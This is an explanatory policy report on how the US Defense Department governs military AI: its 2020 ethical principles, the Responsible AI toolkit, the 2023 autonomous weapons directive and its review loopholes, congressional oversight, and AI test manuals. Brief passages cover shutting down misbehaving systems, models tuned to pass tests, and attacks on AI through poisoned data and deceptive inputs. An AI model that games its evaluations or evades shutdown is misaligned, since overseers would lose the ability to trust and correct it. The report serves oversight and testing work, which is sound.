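In 2018, Secretary of Defense James Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the board worked on the principles for 15 months. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables, where AI researchers sat with retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested the draft in a tabletop exercise and in a classified session with a "red team", a group whose job is to find faults.

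The 16-member board approved five principles and 12 recommendations at a public meeting on October 31, 2019, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles*. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted at the time that these proposals did not bind the department. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, keeping all five headings but changing the text under each.

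| Principle | The board's proposal, 2019 | The department's version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for how an AI system is developed, deployed and used, and for its outcomes | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias |
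| Traceable | AI engineering is advanced enough for technical experts to understand the department's systems | Developers build each capability so that the relevant personnel understand it |
| Reliable | A defined domain of use; tests of safety, security and robustness throughout the system's life | Defined uses; tests of safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm; a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it escalates or misbehaves | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences; the department can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves |

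Some of Esper's edits strengthened the board's text. He changed "should" to "will". He applied traceability to each capability, whereas the board had set it as a goal for the whole engineering discipline. His version also covers "relevant personnel", who might include operators and commanders as well as engineers. But he dropped responsibility for outcomes and replaced robustness with effectiveness. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, and it is where learned software tends to be weakest.

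The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) complained that the principles had little detail about how to apply them on the battlefield, and that people could interpret "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in many ways. That criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the autonomous weapons directive, which also left "appropriate" undefined. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* later argued that the department needed better definitions before it could implement its principles. It suggested taking most of the definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, while keeping "responsible" and "traceable" as terms specific to the military.

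Vague principles can still work if somebody has the authority to interpret them, so the board recommended a senior committee, reporting to the Deputy Secretary, to make sure that AI projects were consistent with the principles. It also wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to assess how well the department was applying them and to sort the department's uses of AI by risk, so that mature, harmless applications could move quickly while immature or dangerous ones got more scrutiny. JAIC's *A Closer Look* says that when the department adopted the principles, it made the center the "focal point for coordinating implementation", a much smaller job than deciding whether a project complies.

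### The 2021 memorandum and the Pathway

Hicks reaffirmed the principles on May 26, 2021, in a memorandum to the department's leaders. That memorandum, from the Department of Defense (2021), made the principles apply to AI of any scale, in offices as well as in combat. It also set out six "foundational tenets" for what the department calls Responsible AI:

1. Governance: oversight and accountability, both within each component and across the department.
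2. Warfighter trust: training for users, and a test framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and feedback from users.
3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools and guidance for programs from design onward, based on systems engineering and risk management.
4. Requirements validation: Responsible AI written into the formal requirements for new systems.
5. Ecosystem: cooperation with universities, industry and allies.
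6. Workforce: hiring, training and keeping people who understand the subject.

The fourth tenet had the most potential to change what contractors built. Contractors design to formal requirements and testers check against them, so programs cannot easily ignore a demand written into those requirements. But Hicks limited the tenet to "applicable" requirements and did not define which ones qualified.

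To carry out the tenets, Hicks created a Responsible AI Working Council, which the center's director ran. Its members were colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank. They came from the services, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and many Pentagon offices. These included the department's main oversight offices, such as those of the General Counsel, the Inspector General and the operational test director. Hicks assigned the council to draft a strategy, plan for a skilled workforce and recommend changes to acquisition. She did not give it individual systems to review or the power to reject them.

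Hicks wanted the final Responsible AI strategy within 150 days, which meant late October 2021. In March 2022, RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* found that the department was still struggling with how to make Responsible AI part of the institution. Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022, about eight months late.

The Pathway is a 47-page plan with goals and estimated timelines under each tenet, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). It contains 64 "lines of effort", or assignments, for particular offices and components. Each component had to appoint a Responsible AI lead, and this was one of the first assignments the department completed, officials told GAO. Within a year, the leads were to send the AI office examples of good practice, failure modes and ways of reducing risk. Under the Pathway, components had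 to find the people and resources for their own lines of effort, so a component with other priorities could fall behind without openly refusing to do anything.

### What traceability means for a program manager

Applying the principle of traceability to an actual program takes many steps. For a hypothetical manager buying software that recognizes tanks in images, the 2020 principle requires that the relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, aided by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Hicks repeated this in 2021 and ordered offices to develop tools and guidance for applying the principles. At this stage the manager knows the goal but has no specific document to produce.

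The Pathway's lines of effort assigned work to offices, not to individual programs. GAO describes their aim as developing the tools, processes and resources needed to apply the principles at each stage of an AI system's life. The most important result for program managers was a toolkit that CDAO released in November 2023. *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), CDAO's announcement of the release, calls the toolkit a key product of the Pathway.

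The toolkit centers on a long questionnaire called SHIELD. A project team starts by identifying the laws, policies and risks that apply to its system, and records each risk or opportunity in a short "statement of concern". The team then decides how to measure those concerns, tries to reduce the risks, evaluates the results, updates its records, and monitors the system in use. A role matrix shows which team member should handle each item, so that a program manager does not have to answer technical questions alone. The toolkit also includes a guide to finding risks and a list of more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source, to help with the measurements.

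Here traceability finally turns into things a manager can produce. The questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* call for:

- A data card, with a record of where the training data came from, who collected and labeled it, and what anyone changed. The team also considers whether the data is stale, or unrepresentative of the place where troops will use the system.
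- Model and system cards, which describe the model and the larger system around it in terms that people with different levels of expertise can follow.
- A traceability matrix, which links each version of the model to its verification and validation results.
- Contract terms that give the government documentation, access to the data, and access to the model for audits, and an agreement with the vendor on who is accountable if the system fails.
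- Procedures for audits, incident reports and finding the root causes of failures, before deployment.
- A budget for all of this, including updates to the cards and the matrix.

For the tank classifier, the data card might show that almost every training image has a summer landscape. The matrix might show that version 3 passed the field test but that nobody has tested the retrained version 4, which is about to go to the troops. These records take little work if the team keeps them from the start, but they may be impossible to reconstruct two years later, after the vendor's engineers have moved on.

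The toolkit also marks some questions as "gates", which a team should settle before it moves to the next stage of development. The gates are only advisory; the toolkit's designers do not recommend continuing while one is unresolved. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the introduction to the website, explains that projects may need to define the gates more concretely, including the performance thresholds. In the released version, a program could set its own thresholds and decide whether it had met them. The designers planned a later tool to establish who was accountable for setting and passing the gates.

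### Where the duty binds

The toolkit is voluntary. CDAO says it has no legal or policy authority in itself, so the tank program's manager does not have to use it.

The principles and Hicks's memorandum have more authority because they came from officials who outrank every program manager. But they contain little about traceability that a manager could clearly violate. A manager with no data cards could still claim that the relevant people had an appropriate understanding of the system. The memorandum's firmest requirements were deadlines for naming council members and delivering papers, which applied to the leaders of Pentagon offices and the services.

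The duty is firmer for weapons because the autonomous weapons directive, as revised in 2023, requires projects to show that they have plans for keeping the system consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway. CDAO suggests using the toolkit for this purpose, which gives the voluntary questionnaire some indirect force. It was also preparing a package of supporting documents for such reviews. The directive does not cover AI outside weapon systems, as the Defense Innovation Board had noted of the 2012 version. It therefore places no binding requirement on software like Maven's, which helps people find targets but does not fire at them.

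A contract can also make the toolkit's advice binding. If the manager writes model cards and audit access into the contract for the tank classifier, the vendor has to supply them. Without those terms, the government may have no right to see the data. Prompting managers to ask for training records before signing may be the toolkit's most practical contribution. But the manager still decides whether to ask, and may be under pressure to sign quickly.

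### Who could refuse a system

The department's main argument for this design was that commanders hesitate to rely on software they do not understand, so evidence that it works should build trust and speed adoption. GAO finds this reasoning in the Pathway. Johnson and Hanna (2024) made the same case in their slides, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, which presented assurance as the value of Responsible AI. Matthew Johnson was the AI office's acting chief of Responsible AI at the time. The office had an interest in this argument because it let officials promote ethics to people who cared mostly about speed.

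The argument is plausible, but the department offered little evidence for it. Trust can also grow without good reason, as the Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode did. The toolkit's designers recognized this problem, as they wrote of "justified" confidence and wanted programs to measure it. But a program has less reason to look for unjustified confidence if its leaders judge it by how many people use its software.

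A stronger argument for leaving execution to the components is that they know their own systems. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 reported uses of AI by February 2026. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and software agents. No single error rate would suit them all. A maintenance program can tolerate false alarms if it rarely misses a failing engine, while a false alarm in target recognition may mean an attack on a school bus. The people who run a program are best placed to know which errors matter and what the data leaves out. A central office that had to approve every system would need a large expert staff, and the AI office never came close to having one for this work. In February 2026, it had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

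One objection to this arrangement is that nobody in the Responsible AI program could refuse a system. The AI office could write policy, the working council could discuss problems, and the component leads could report them, but a program manager could skip the data card or move a gate without permission from any of them. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites GAO findings that the council did not even meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

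Other people already had the power to refuse, which partly answers this objection. Lawyers review weapons, security officials decide whether software may run on military networks, and the operational test office can hold up a major program's tests. The toolkit's gates were meant to supply such reviews with evidence, and a reviewer who receives a good traceability matrix will ask better questions. But each reviewer has a specific job, so a system could satisfy everyone with a veto and still fall short of the principles. A security official can approve a network connection for a classifier that has never been trained or tested on images of snow, and the operational test office oversees only a fraction of the department's programs.

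The AI office was also poorly placed to oppose the adoption of AI systems. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division's task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. This combination resembles the one that helped persuade Congress to create a separate operational test office, although it is possible to do both jobs honestly.

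The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 recommendations could have been combined into a compromise. The department could have sorted its uses of AI by risk, let the services manage payroll software and maintenance forecasts on their own, and had a senior committee examine the few systems whose failure might kill people. This would have required far fewer experts than reviewing everything. Hicks instead set up a working council whose members were several ranks lower and which dealt with the program as a whole rather than with individual systems.

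## The revised directive and what is known of its reviews, 2023 to 2026

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued a revised autonomous weapons directive on January 25, 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office had rewritten it, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. The department still did not prohibit any type of weapon, and most weapons that had needed the senior review still needed it. The revision mainly changed who approves a weapon, whom a program can ask for advice, and what the program must document. Since then, officials have declined to say whether any weapon has gone through the review.

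A former official from Horowitz's office wrote in War on the Rocks that the old directive needed an update partly because so many people had misunderstood it. The war in Ukraine was another reason, because jamming there disrupted remotely piloted drones and made weapons that can finish an attack on their own more valuable.

### What Hicks changed

The 2012 directive gave a vote to an under secretary whose post the department later split into two, as CSIS pointed out before the revision. The new text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), gives a vote to both successors. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering votes before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment votes before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who replaces the Chairman in the reviews,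 vote at both stages.

One of the officials who review a finished weapon therefore did not approve its development. But the reviewers are no more independent than before. The department's acquisition chief still votes on whether to field a weapon. The research chief has supervised the AI office since August 2025, so an official responsible for expanding the use of AI now helps decide which autonomous weapons may enter development.

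The reviewers must also check seven criteria at each stage, up from five before development and six before fielding. Before development, they must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. If the weapon uses AI, they must also verify that it will be consistent with the department's AI ethical principles. Before fielding, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

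Three officials can now refuse a weapon for violating the AI principles, so the principles' vague wording could matter. Hicks told the research chief and the AI office to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Until they do, reviewers have little basis for judging whether a weapon is "traceable".

Several new definitions close gaps. "Fielding" now means putting a weapon into operational use by any purchasing route, including the middle tier, so a service cannot avoid the review by calling the weapon a prototype. The testing rules also apply to every route, whether or not the program is on the oversight list. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so a program could dispute whether retraining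 its target-recognition model requires a new review.

Hicks also created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the AI office, the operational test office and four parts of the Joint Staff. The group helps the senior officials with their reviews. A military service can also ask it whether a weapon needs the review and what problems are likely to come up. Horowitz described the group as a "clearing house" for people with questions. The new directive names an office to receive requests for review, which Scharre had noted the old one did not do.

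The group only advises, and a service does not have to consult it. A program that decides its weapon is exempt should now explain why in writing before formal development and again before fielding, which at least leaves a record for auditors.

Two other changes loosened the rules. In 2012 all three reviewing officials apparently had to jointly request a waiver from the Deputy Secretary. Now any one of the four voting officials may request one in cases of "urgent military need". The new text also drops the express exclusion of the legal review from the waiver, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

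Hicks also added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking "materiel", meaning equipment. Uncrewed ships need to shoot down incoming missiles as much as crewed ones do. The exemption for bases and crewed platforms covers only "local defense" against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers, but the new one has neither limit. The department also seems to count crewed vehicles as equipment. On a plain reading, a supervised weapon could sink a crewed boat to protect an uncrewed one without any senior official having reviewed the weapon.

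### Two weapons and one set of rules

The directive now includes a flowchart that helps programs determine whether they need the review. The table shows how the same rules apply to two hypothetical weapons. The first is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operator specifies the area and the model of tank to look for. The second is an interceptor that protects a staffed base from drones. It picks its own targets from the incoming swarm while an operator watches, ready to stop it.

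| Question | Loitering munition | Base interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a weapon that the directive covers? | Yes | Yes |
| Once activated, can it select and engage targets without an operator? | Yes | Yes |
| Is its force limited to non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment? | No | No |
| Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks only equipment, in one of the permitted kinds of defense? | No, it is hunting | Yes |
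| Has an earlier senior review already covered it? | No | Does not arise |
| Outcome | Senior review before formal development and again before fielding | No senior review, but a written record of the reason |

Both weapons are autonomous, and they differ only on the question about defense. Giving its operator an abort button would not exempt the munition, because a supervised weapon is exempt only when it is defending something.

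Under the 2012 rules, the munition's sponsor might have avoided the review earlier, at the second question. All the tanks of one model in one area could have counted as a "specific target group" that a person had selected, which would have made the weapon semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules this out by counting a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank, as a specific target group. Robert Work's hypothetical missile, aimed at a Russian battalion, apparently remains semi-autonomous because a battalion is a particular formation.

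Small changes in how either weapon is used can change whether it needs senior review. The munition doesn't need review if its operator selects a particular column of tanks on video before launch. The interceptor does need review if it has to work where jamming may prevent the operator from stopping it, because it is then no longer operator-supervised. It also needs review if its users intend to use it against people or to defend an unoccupied base.

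The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticizes the department's definitions because many existing weapons fit more than one, depending on their mode. Its example is C-RAM, a system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The directive deals with part of the problem by treating a weapon as autonomous if any of its intended modes is. It also requires specific approval before commanders use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. That rule depends on commanders noticing when a new use is no longer exempt.

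The exempt interceptor must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and its design must allow for human judgment.

### What officials have said about reviews

The review remained unused after the Pentagon's 2019 statement. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, published before the revision, reports that Horowitz, whose office was responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process.

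Officials' answers changed after the revision. In the summer of 2023, Horowitz told DefenseScoop that there were "lots of conversations" about different systems but he could not comment on any of them. In September, a spokesperson also declined to discuss particular weapons. When DefenseScoop then asked whether any autonomous weapon had been assessed, and whether silence was now official policy, the spokesperson had nothing to add and gave no reason.

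A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy went further at a conference in August 2023, saying of the review process, "We have started that", and adding that the rigor of the new version was "being put into practice". The expert was unsure how much more to say because the matter was "not unclassified". This is the best public evidence that the review has been used at all, but it is weak because the expert may have meant either a formal review by the senior officials or only early consultations with the working group.

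The silence is also hard to interpret. The department may have stopped answering "none" because it has something to hide, or it may have adopted the policy before the first review so that a later silence would reveal nothing. It has good reason not to name weapons, because an enemy who knows that a missile picks its own targets can prepare decoys. That reason applies much less to a count of weapons approved and refused, which the department was willing to give in 2019.

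In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Horowitz, who had by then left government, discussed the directive for the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the article does not name any weapon that passed or failed review.

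The obvious candidates for review were the drones of Replicator, a program Hicks launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. That November, the Associated Press published *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), a title that matched what many people expected. Hicks said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

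No public record shows whether any Replicator drone went through the senior review. Many may not have needed to, because the directive does not cover unarmed drones, however well they fly themselves, and an armed drone that attacks only targets its operator has chosen is semi-autonomous. The need for review depends on whether any version could choose its own targets, and the department has not said. That question remains even though the program has been replaced. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has taken over from Replicator, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department is now organizing an Autonomous Warfare Command.

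### What Congress has asked to know

Congress responded to the lack of information with three reporting requirements, each in an annual defense authorization act.

| Act | Section | What the Secretary must give Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 251 | Notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with a description and the reasons |
| Fiscal 2025 | 1066 | A yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029 |
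| Fiscal 2026 | 1061 | Notice of any waiver under the directive; information on legal reviews in the yearly report |

The yearly report should be the most revealing of these. The first was due by December 31, 2025, and had to include a "comprehensive list" of systems, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. According to a summary of section 1066, the U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the first report should also cover any earlier periods the Secretary considers relevant, and a report may have a classified annex. An accurate first report would show whether the senior review has ever been used. No public version appears to exist, and no public record shows whether the committees received it.

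The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* summarizes Section 1061, which introduced a duty to disclose waivers. The committees should now learn of waivers, though the law gives them no power to stop one. All three provisions inform Congress about decisions the department has already made. A committee that disliked a decision would have to use its usual tools, such as hearings, budget cuts or new legislation.

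The bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text in June 2026 that would write the senior review into law. The department could then no longer abolish the review on its own. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which testers and auditors have never had for autonomous weapons.

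The Senate text also includes requirements meant to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment." Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how the systems selected targets. Read strictly, these requirements go beyond the directive, which allows a weapon that nobody can recall after launch as long as it stays within the limits its commander intended. NOTUS still found that the bill gave too little detail about what human judgment would look like, and the required features do not establish how much judgment is enough.

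The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave most of the details to the department. Liang called final passage of the Senate language uncertain.

### The overdue update

President Trump had separately ordered an update of the directive five days before the Senate committee finished its bill. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version and required a review every year after that. By early December 2026 the department had apparently announced no new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest publicly known. The department might have issued an update without publishing it, but section 251 would still require it to notify the defense committees.

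It is unclear whether an update would loosen or tighten the directive. The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a review by three busy officials could easily be seen as one. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Applied strictly to munitions, that requirement would be tougher than any in the current directive.

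Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including from semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets, neither of which the senior review covers. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, in the hope that an allied country would then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. NOTUS reported about a week later that he had received no reply.

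### Loopholes, and the case for a clear procedure

Human Rights Watch and other critics argue that the directive leaves too many ways around its safeguards. Several provisions support this criticism. One official can now request a waiver, the new exemption is loosely worded, the program makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt, and the department can rewrite the entire directive. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch also questioned the department's intentions. Anthropic, an AI company, had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called this a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development.

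That inference is only partly sound. A department can reject a supplier's limits and still keep its own, and the directive remained in force throughout the dispute. But an internal rule depends on leaders' willingness to keep it, so evidence about their attitude matters.

Defenders reply that a clear procedure is itself a safeguard. An article in Lawfare describes the directive as a way to identify weapons autonomous enough to need scrutiny beyond the usual requirements. The argument has some force, because named officials have to approve the weapon, so someone can be held responsible if it fails. Program managers who know early what evidence the reviewers will want can plan tests to produce it, and a service that knows where to ask is less likely to mislabel a weapon out of confusion. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about an update because he trusted the military to insist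 on reliable weapons, though he also thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

However, the defenders' case depends on the review procedure being used, and the department will not confirm that it is. Correcting the mistaken belief that autonomous weapons are banned may also remove a restraint and lead to more proposals for such weapons. The procedure would be an improvement only if the reviews separated acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones better than the mistaken belief did.

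As recently as June 2026, a department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, and true only in the weaker sense that a person decides to launch the weapon and answers for the result. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap, but favors updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

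CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a larger change: the directive should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is built into a munition or runs as software commanding one. The paper argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, while the important choices are moving into the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. It does not aim to slow work on autonomy, and recommends that the military start experimenting now, on its own training ranges, because Russia is already learning from combat.

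The proposal addresses a real weakness, but the new wording might change less than intended. The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the department's military dictionary, which includes related equipment, so software that both chose a target and sent a drone to hit it would arguably need the senior review already. Software that only recommends targets would fall outside both the current and proposed definitions, because a person still selects the target.

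Recommendations can also be wrong. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The article does not establish that software selected the school, but a senior review of the munition would not have caught an error in a target list.

CSIS also suggests covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would bring in the recommending software and much else, all of which the same few officials would have to review. Much of this software changes every few weeks, and someone would have to decide which updates were big enough to need a new approval. The working group could advise on that only if a service asked.

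## How AI systems are supposed to be tested: manuals and assurance cases, 2022 to 2025

The autonomous weapons directive requires realistic tests but gives no method for running them on software that learns. Between 2022 and 2025, three Pentagon offices tried to supply one. The AI office published test frameworks and shared software. The operational test office issued a manual, and the developmental test office, which works for the research and engineering chief, issued two guidebooks. Only the manual is binding on programs, and none of the documents sets a score that a system must reach.

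In slides from 2023, DOT&E, the operational test office, identified a risk that the services would field AI before testers could define adequate testing and carry it out. Its researchers were still working out what "adequate" meant for AI.

### The AI office's four frameworks

CDAO (2024) announced four test frameworks in May 2024, each for a different level at which an AI system can fail. The faults in the table are hypothetical and involve software that recognizes tanks in drone images.

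| Framework | What testers examine | A fault it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model by itself, and its data | The model finds tanks in summer fields but not in snow |
| Systems integration | The model inside the real hardware and software | A dirty camera lens ruins its performance |
| Human-systems integration | Whether people can understand, supervise and use it | Analysts stop checking its labels |
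| Operational | The whole capability on realistic missions, against a realistic enemy | Netting over the tanks defeats it |

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes model testing, which starts with data. Developers fit the model to one part of the data, tune it on another, and set a third aside for testing. Testers should look at correctness, bias, robustness and whether anyone can explain the model's outputs. One suggested technique is metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output is what it should be. For example, a mirror image of a tank should still be classified as a tank.

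Integration testers add components one at a time, because a fault is much easier to trace when only one thing has changed. They check functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. If the results lead developers to retrain the model, testers must retest the model alone before continuing.

The framework for human users has 13 concepts, from workload to the quality of training. Its treatment of trust is the most useful part. Testers measure how much operators rely on the system under different conditions and compare that with how well it performs under each. This comparison could expose misplaced trust like the Army's in Patriot. The people in the trial should be representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. The AI office found no ready-made measurements for two of the concepts: how well a system explains its outputs to users,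 and emergence, meaning unplanned behavior that arises when systems and people interact.

The operational framework is the least settled. The AI office concluded that existing methods are insufficient because they assume that results from a small number of test points can predict performance under all other conditions. It also warned that AI needs more frequent tests over a wider range of conditions, but many programs lack the money, time or staff for them.

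The frameworks are optional and meant for working-level government testers, who should start testing during design and continue after fielding. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* lists them as resources alongside self-assessment questions, such as whether an organization has chosen metrics that suit its task.

### Shared test software

Many programs were buying or building their own test tools. CDAO's alternative was the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which its *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022) described as a set of software tools that would work together and support many kinds of model. CDAO asked companies for proposals in November 2022, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* (2022).

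CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists 11 tools, five of which are existing open-source projects. IBM's tool attacks a model with inputs designed to fool it. One from MORSE Corp looks for labeling errors in the test data, since a model that correctly identifies a mislabeled tank would otherwise be marked wrong. Another MORSE tool turns test results into PowerPoint slides.

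The tools are more useful together. NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* describes how one program alters images to mimic the effects of real sensors and another, MAITE, provides a standard way to score models across test conditions. A tester could take clean pictures of tanks, degrade them in steps to mimic progressively worse cameras, and record the point at which the classifier starts to miss the tanks.

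JATIC covers only the model level, and it began with image classification and object detection. Its developers chose the model level because the same tools can serve many missions, whereas testing an integrated system requires knowledge of that system. They wanted testers without machine learning expertise to reach roughly 80 to 90 percent of a full solution. That aim is reasonable given how few experts the department had, but the remaining 10 to 20 percent probably includes the unusual failures that matter most in a weapon. The tools are optional, and there appear to be no public figures on how many programs use them.

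The deck also includes lessons from the office's work with programs. Testers should expect their first choice of metrics to be wrong. They will "almost certainly" divide the data badly on the first attempt, so they should save some for later.

### The manual that binds

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), approved by the department's operational test director, Douglas Schmidt, took effect on December 9, 2024. It covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in every acquisition pathway, including highly classified programs. The military services and defense agencies must follow it through their program managers and test organizations.

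Its most valuable rule concerns who sees the test data. The manual distinguishes four sets:

- Training data, from which the model learns. Nobody may use these to judge operational performance.
- Validation data, on which developers tune the model.
- Test data, which developers and testers share so that both measure the same thing.
- Independent test data, which share no examples with the other sets and which the developers never see.

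The independent test set must resemble real operations, include unfamiliar examples, and allow for faulty inputs. The operational testers keep it with the help of a "trusted agent" whom they and the program manager choose. Developers who have seen the test data can tune a model to pass without meaning to cheat. The law already contains a similar safeguard, which bars contractors from helping to set the criteria for an operational test.

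Each program's test strategy must include a model's accuracy, precision and recall. For a model that looks for tanks in images, accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right, precision is the share of its reported tanks that are real, and recall is the share of real tanks that it finds. If the images contain 100 tanks and the model reports 90, of which 81 are real, its precision is 90% and its recall is 81%. Accuracy alone can mislead when tanks are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 images contain a tank, a model that never reports one is 99% accurate but has zero recall.

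Operational testers must also examine the people and the machine together. They measure how often the system does something unintended, how fast it responds, and whether users can predict its actions and react when it misbehaves. Live-fire testers must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned data and inputs meant to deceive it. Programs must show that they follow the five ethical principles, but the manual refers them to the AI office's voluntary toolkit for the details.

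Like Instruction 5000.98, the manual requires triggers for new tests after fielding and a plan for monitoring the system. It sets no triggers itself, so a manager who wanted few retests could propose few triggers. For programs on the oversight list, the operational test office can object when it reviews the test strategy.

A program on that list also needs the operational test director's approval to depart from the manual, but the manual names no outside official to approve departures by other programs. The acquisition chief enforces the manual only for programs whose major decisions belong to that office. A low-cost targeting program that the director has not put on the list must therefore follow the same rules, but its own service is the main enforcer.

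The manual also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to pursue a goal. These are the hardest kinds of AI to test. The February 2025 guidebook lists vehicle navigation, electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning, so the exclusion covers much more than chatbots. Test plans must still account for "hallucinations", even though the glossary defines them in terms of generated content. The operational test office intended to add these technologies once test procedures for them had matured. There is a case for waiting until testers know how to do the tests, but until the manual is extended, such systems are subject only to the general testing rules, which contain far less about data and models.

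Every program's test team must include AI experts. But nine months later, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) wrote in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that many of the operational test office's most experienced testers were being forced out.

### Two guidebooks for developmental testers

The February 2025 guidebook for the government's developmental testers has the clearest technical explanation of why ordinary test designs can fail on machine-learning software.

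Testers can't try every combination of speed, weather and range, so they normally choose a spread of test points and estimate what happens in between, a method called design of experiments. This works for an aircraft because its behavior mostly changes gradually, and engineers can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. A learned model may fail at scattered points in the middle of its normal range, and engineers have no theory for predicting where. The Department of Defense therefore warns that these test designs tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

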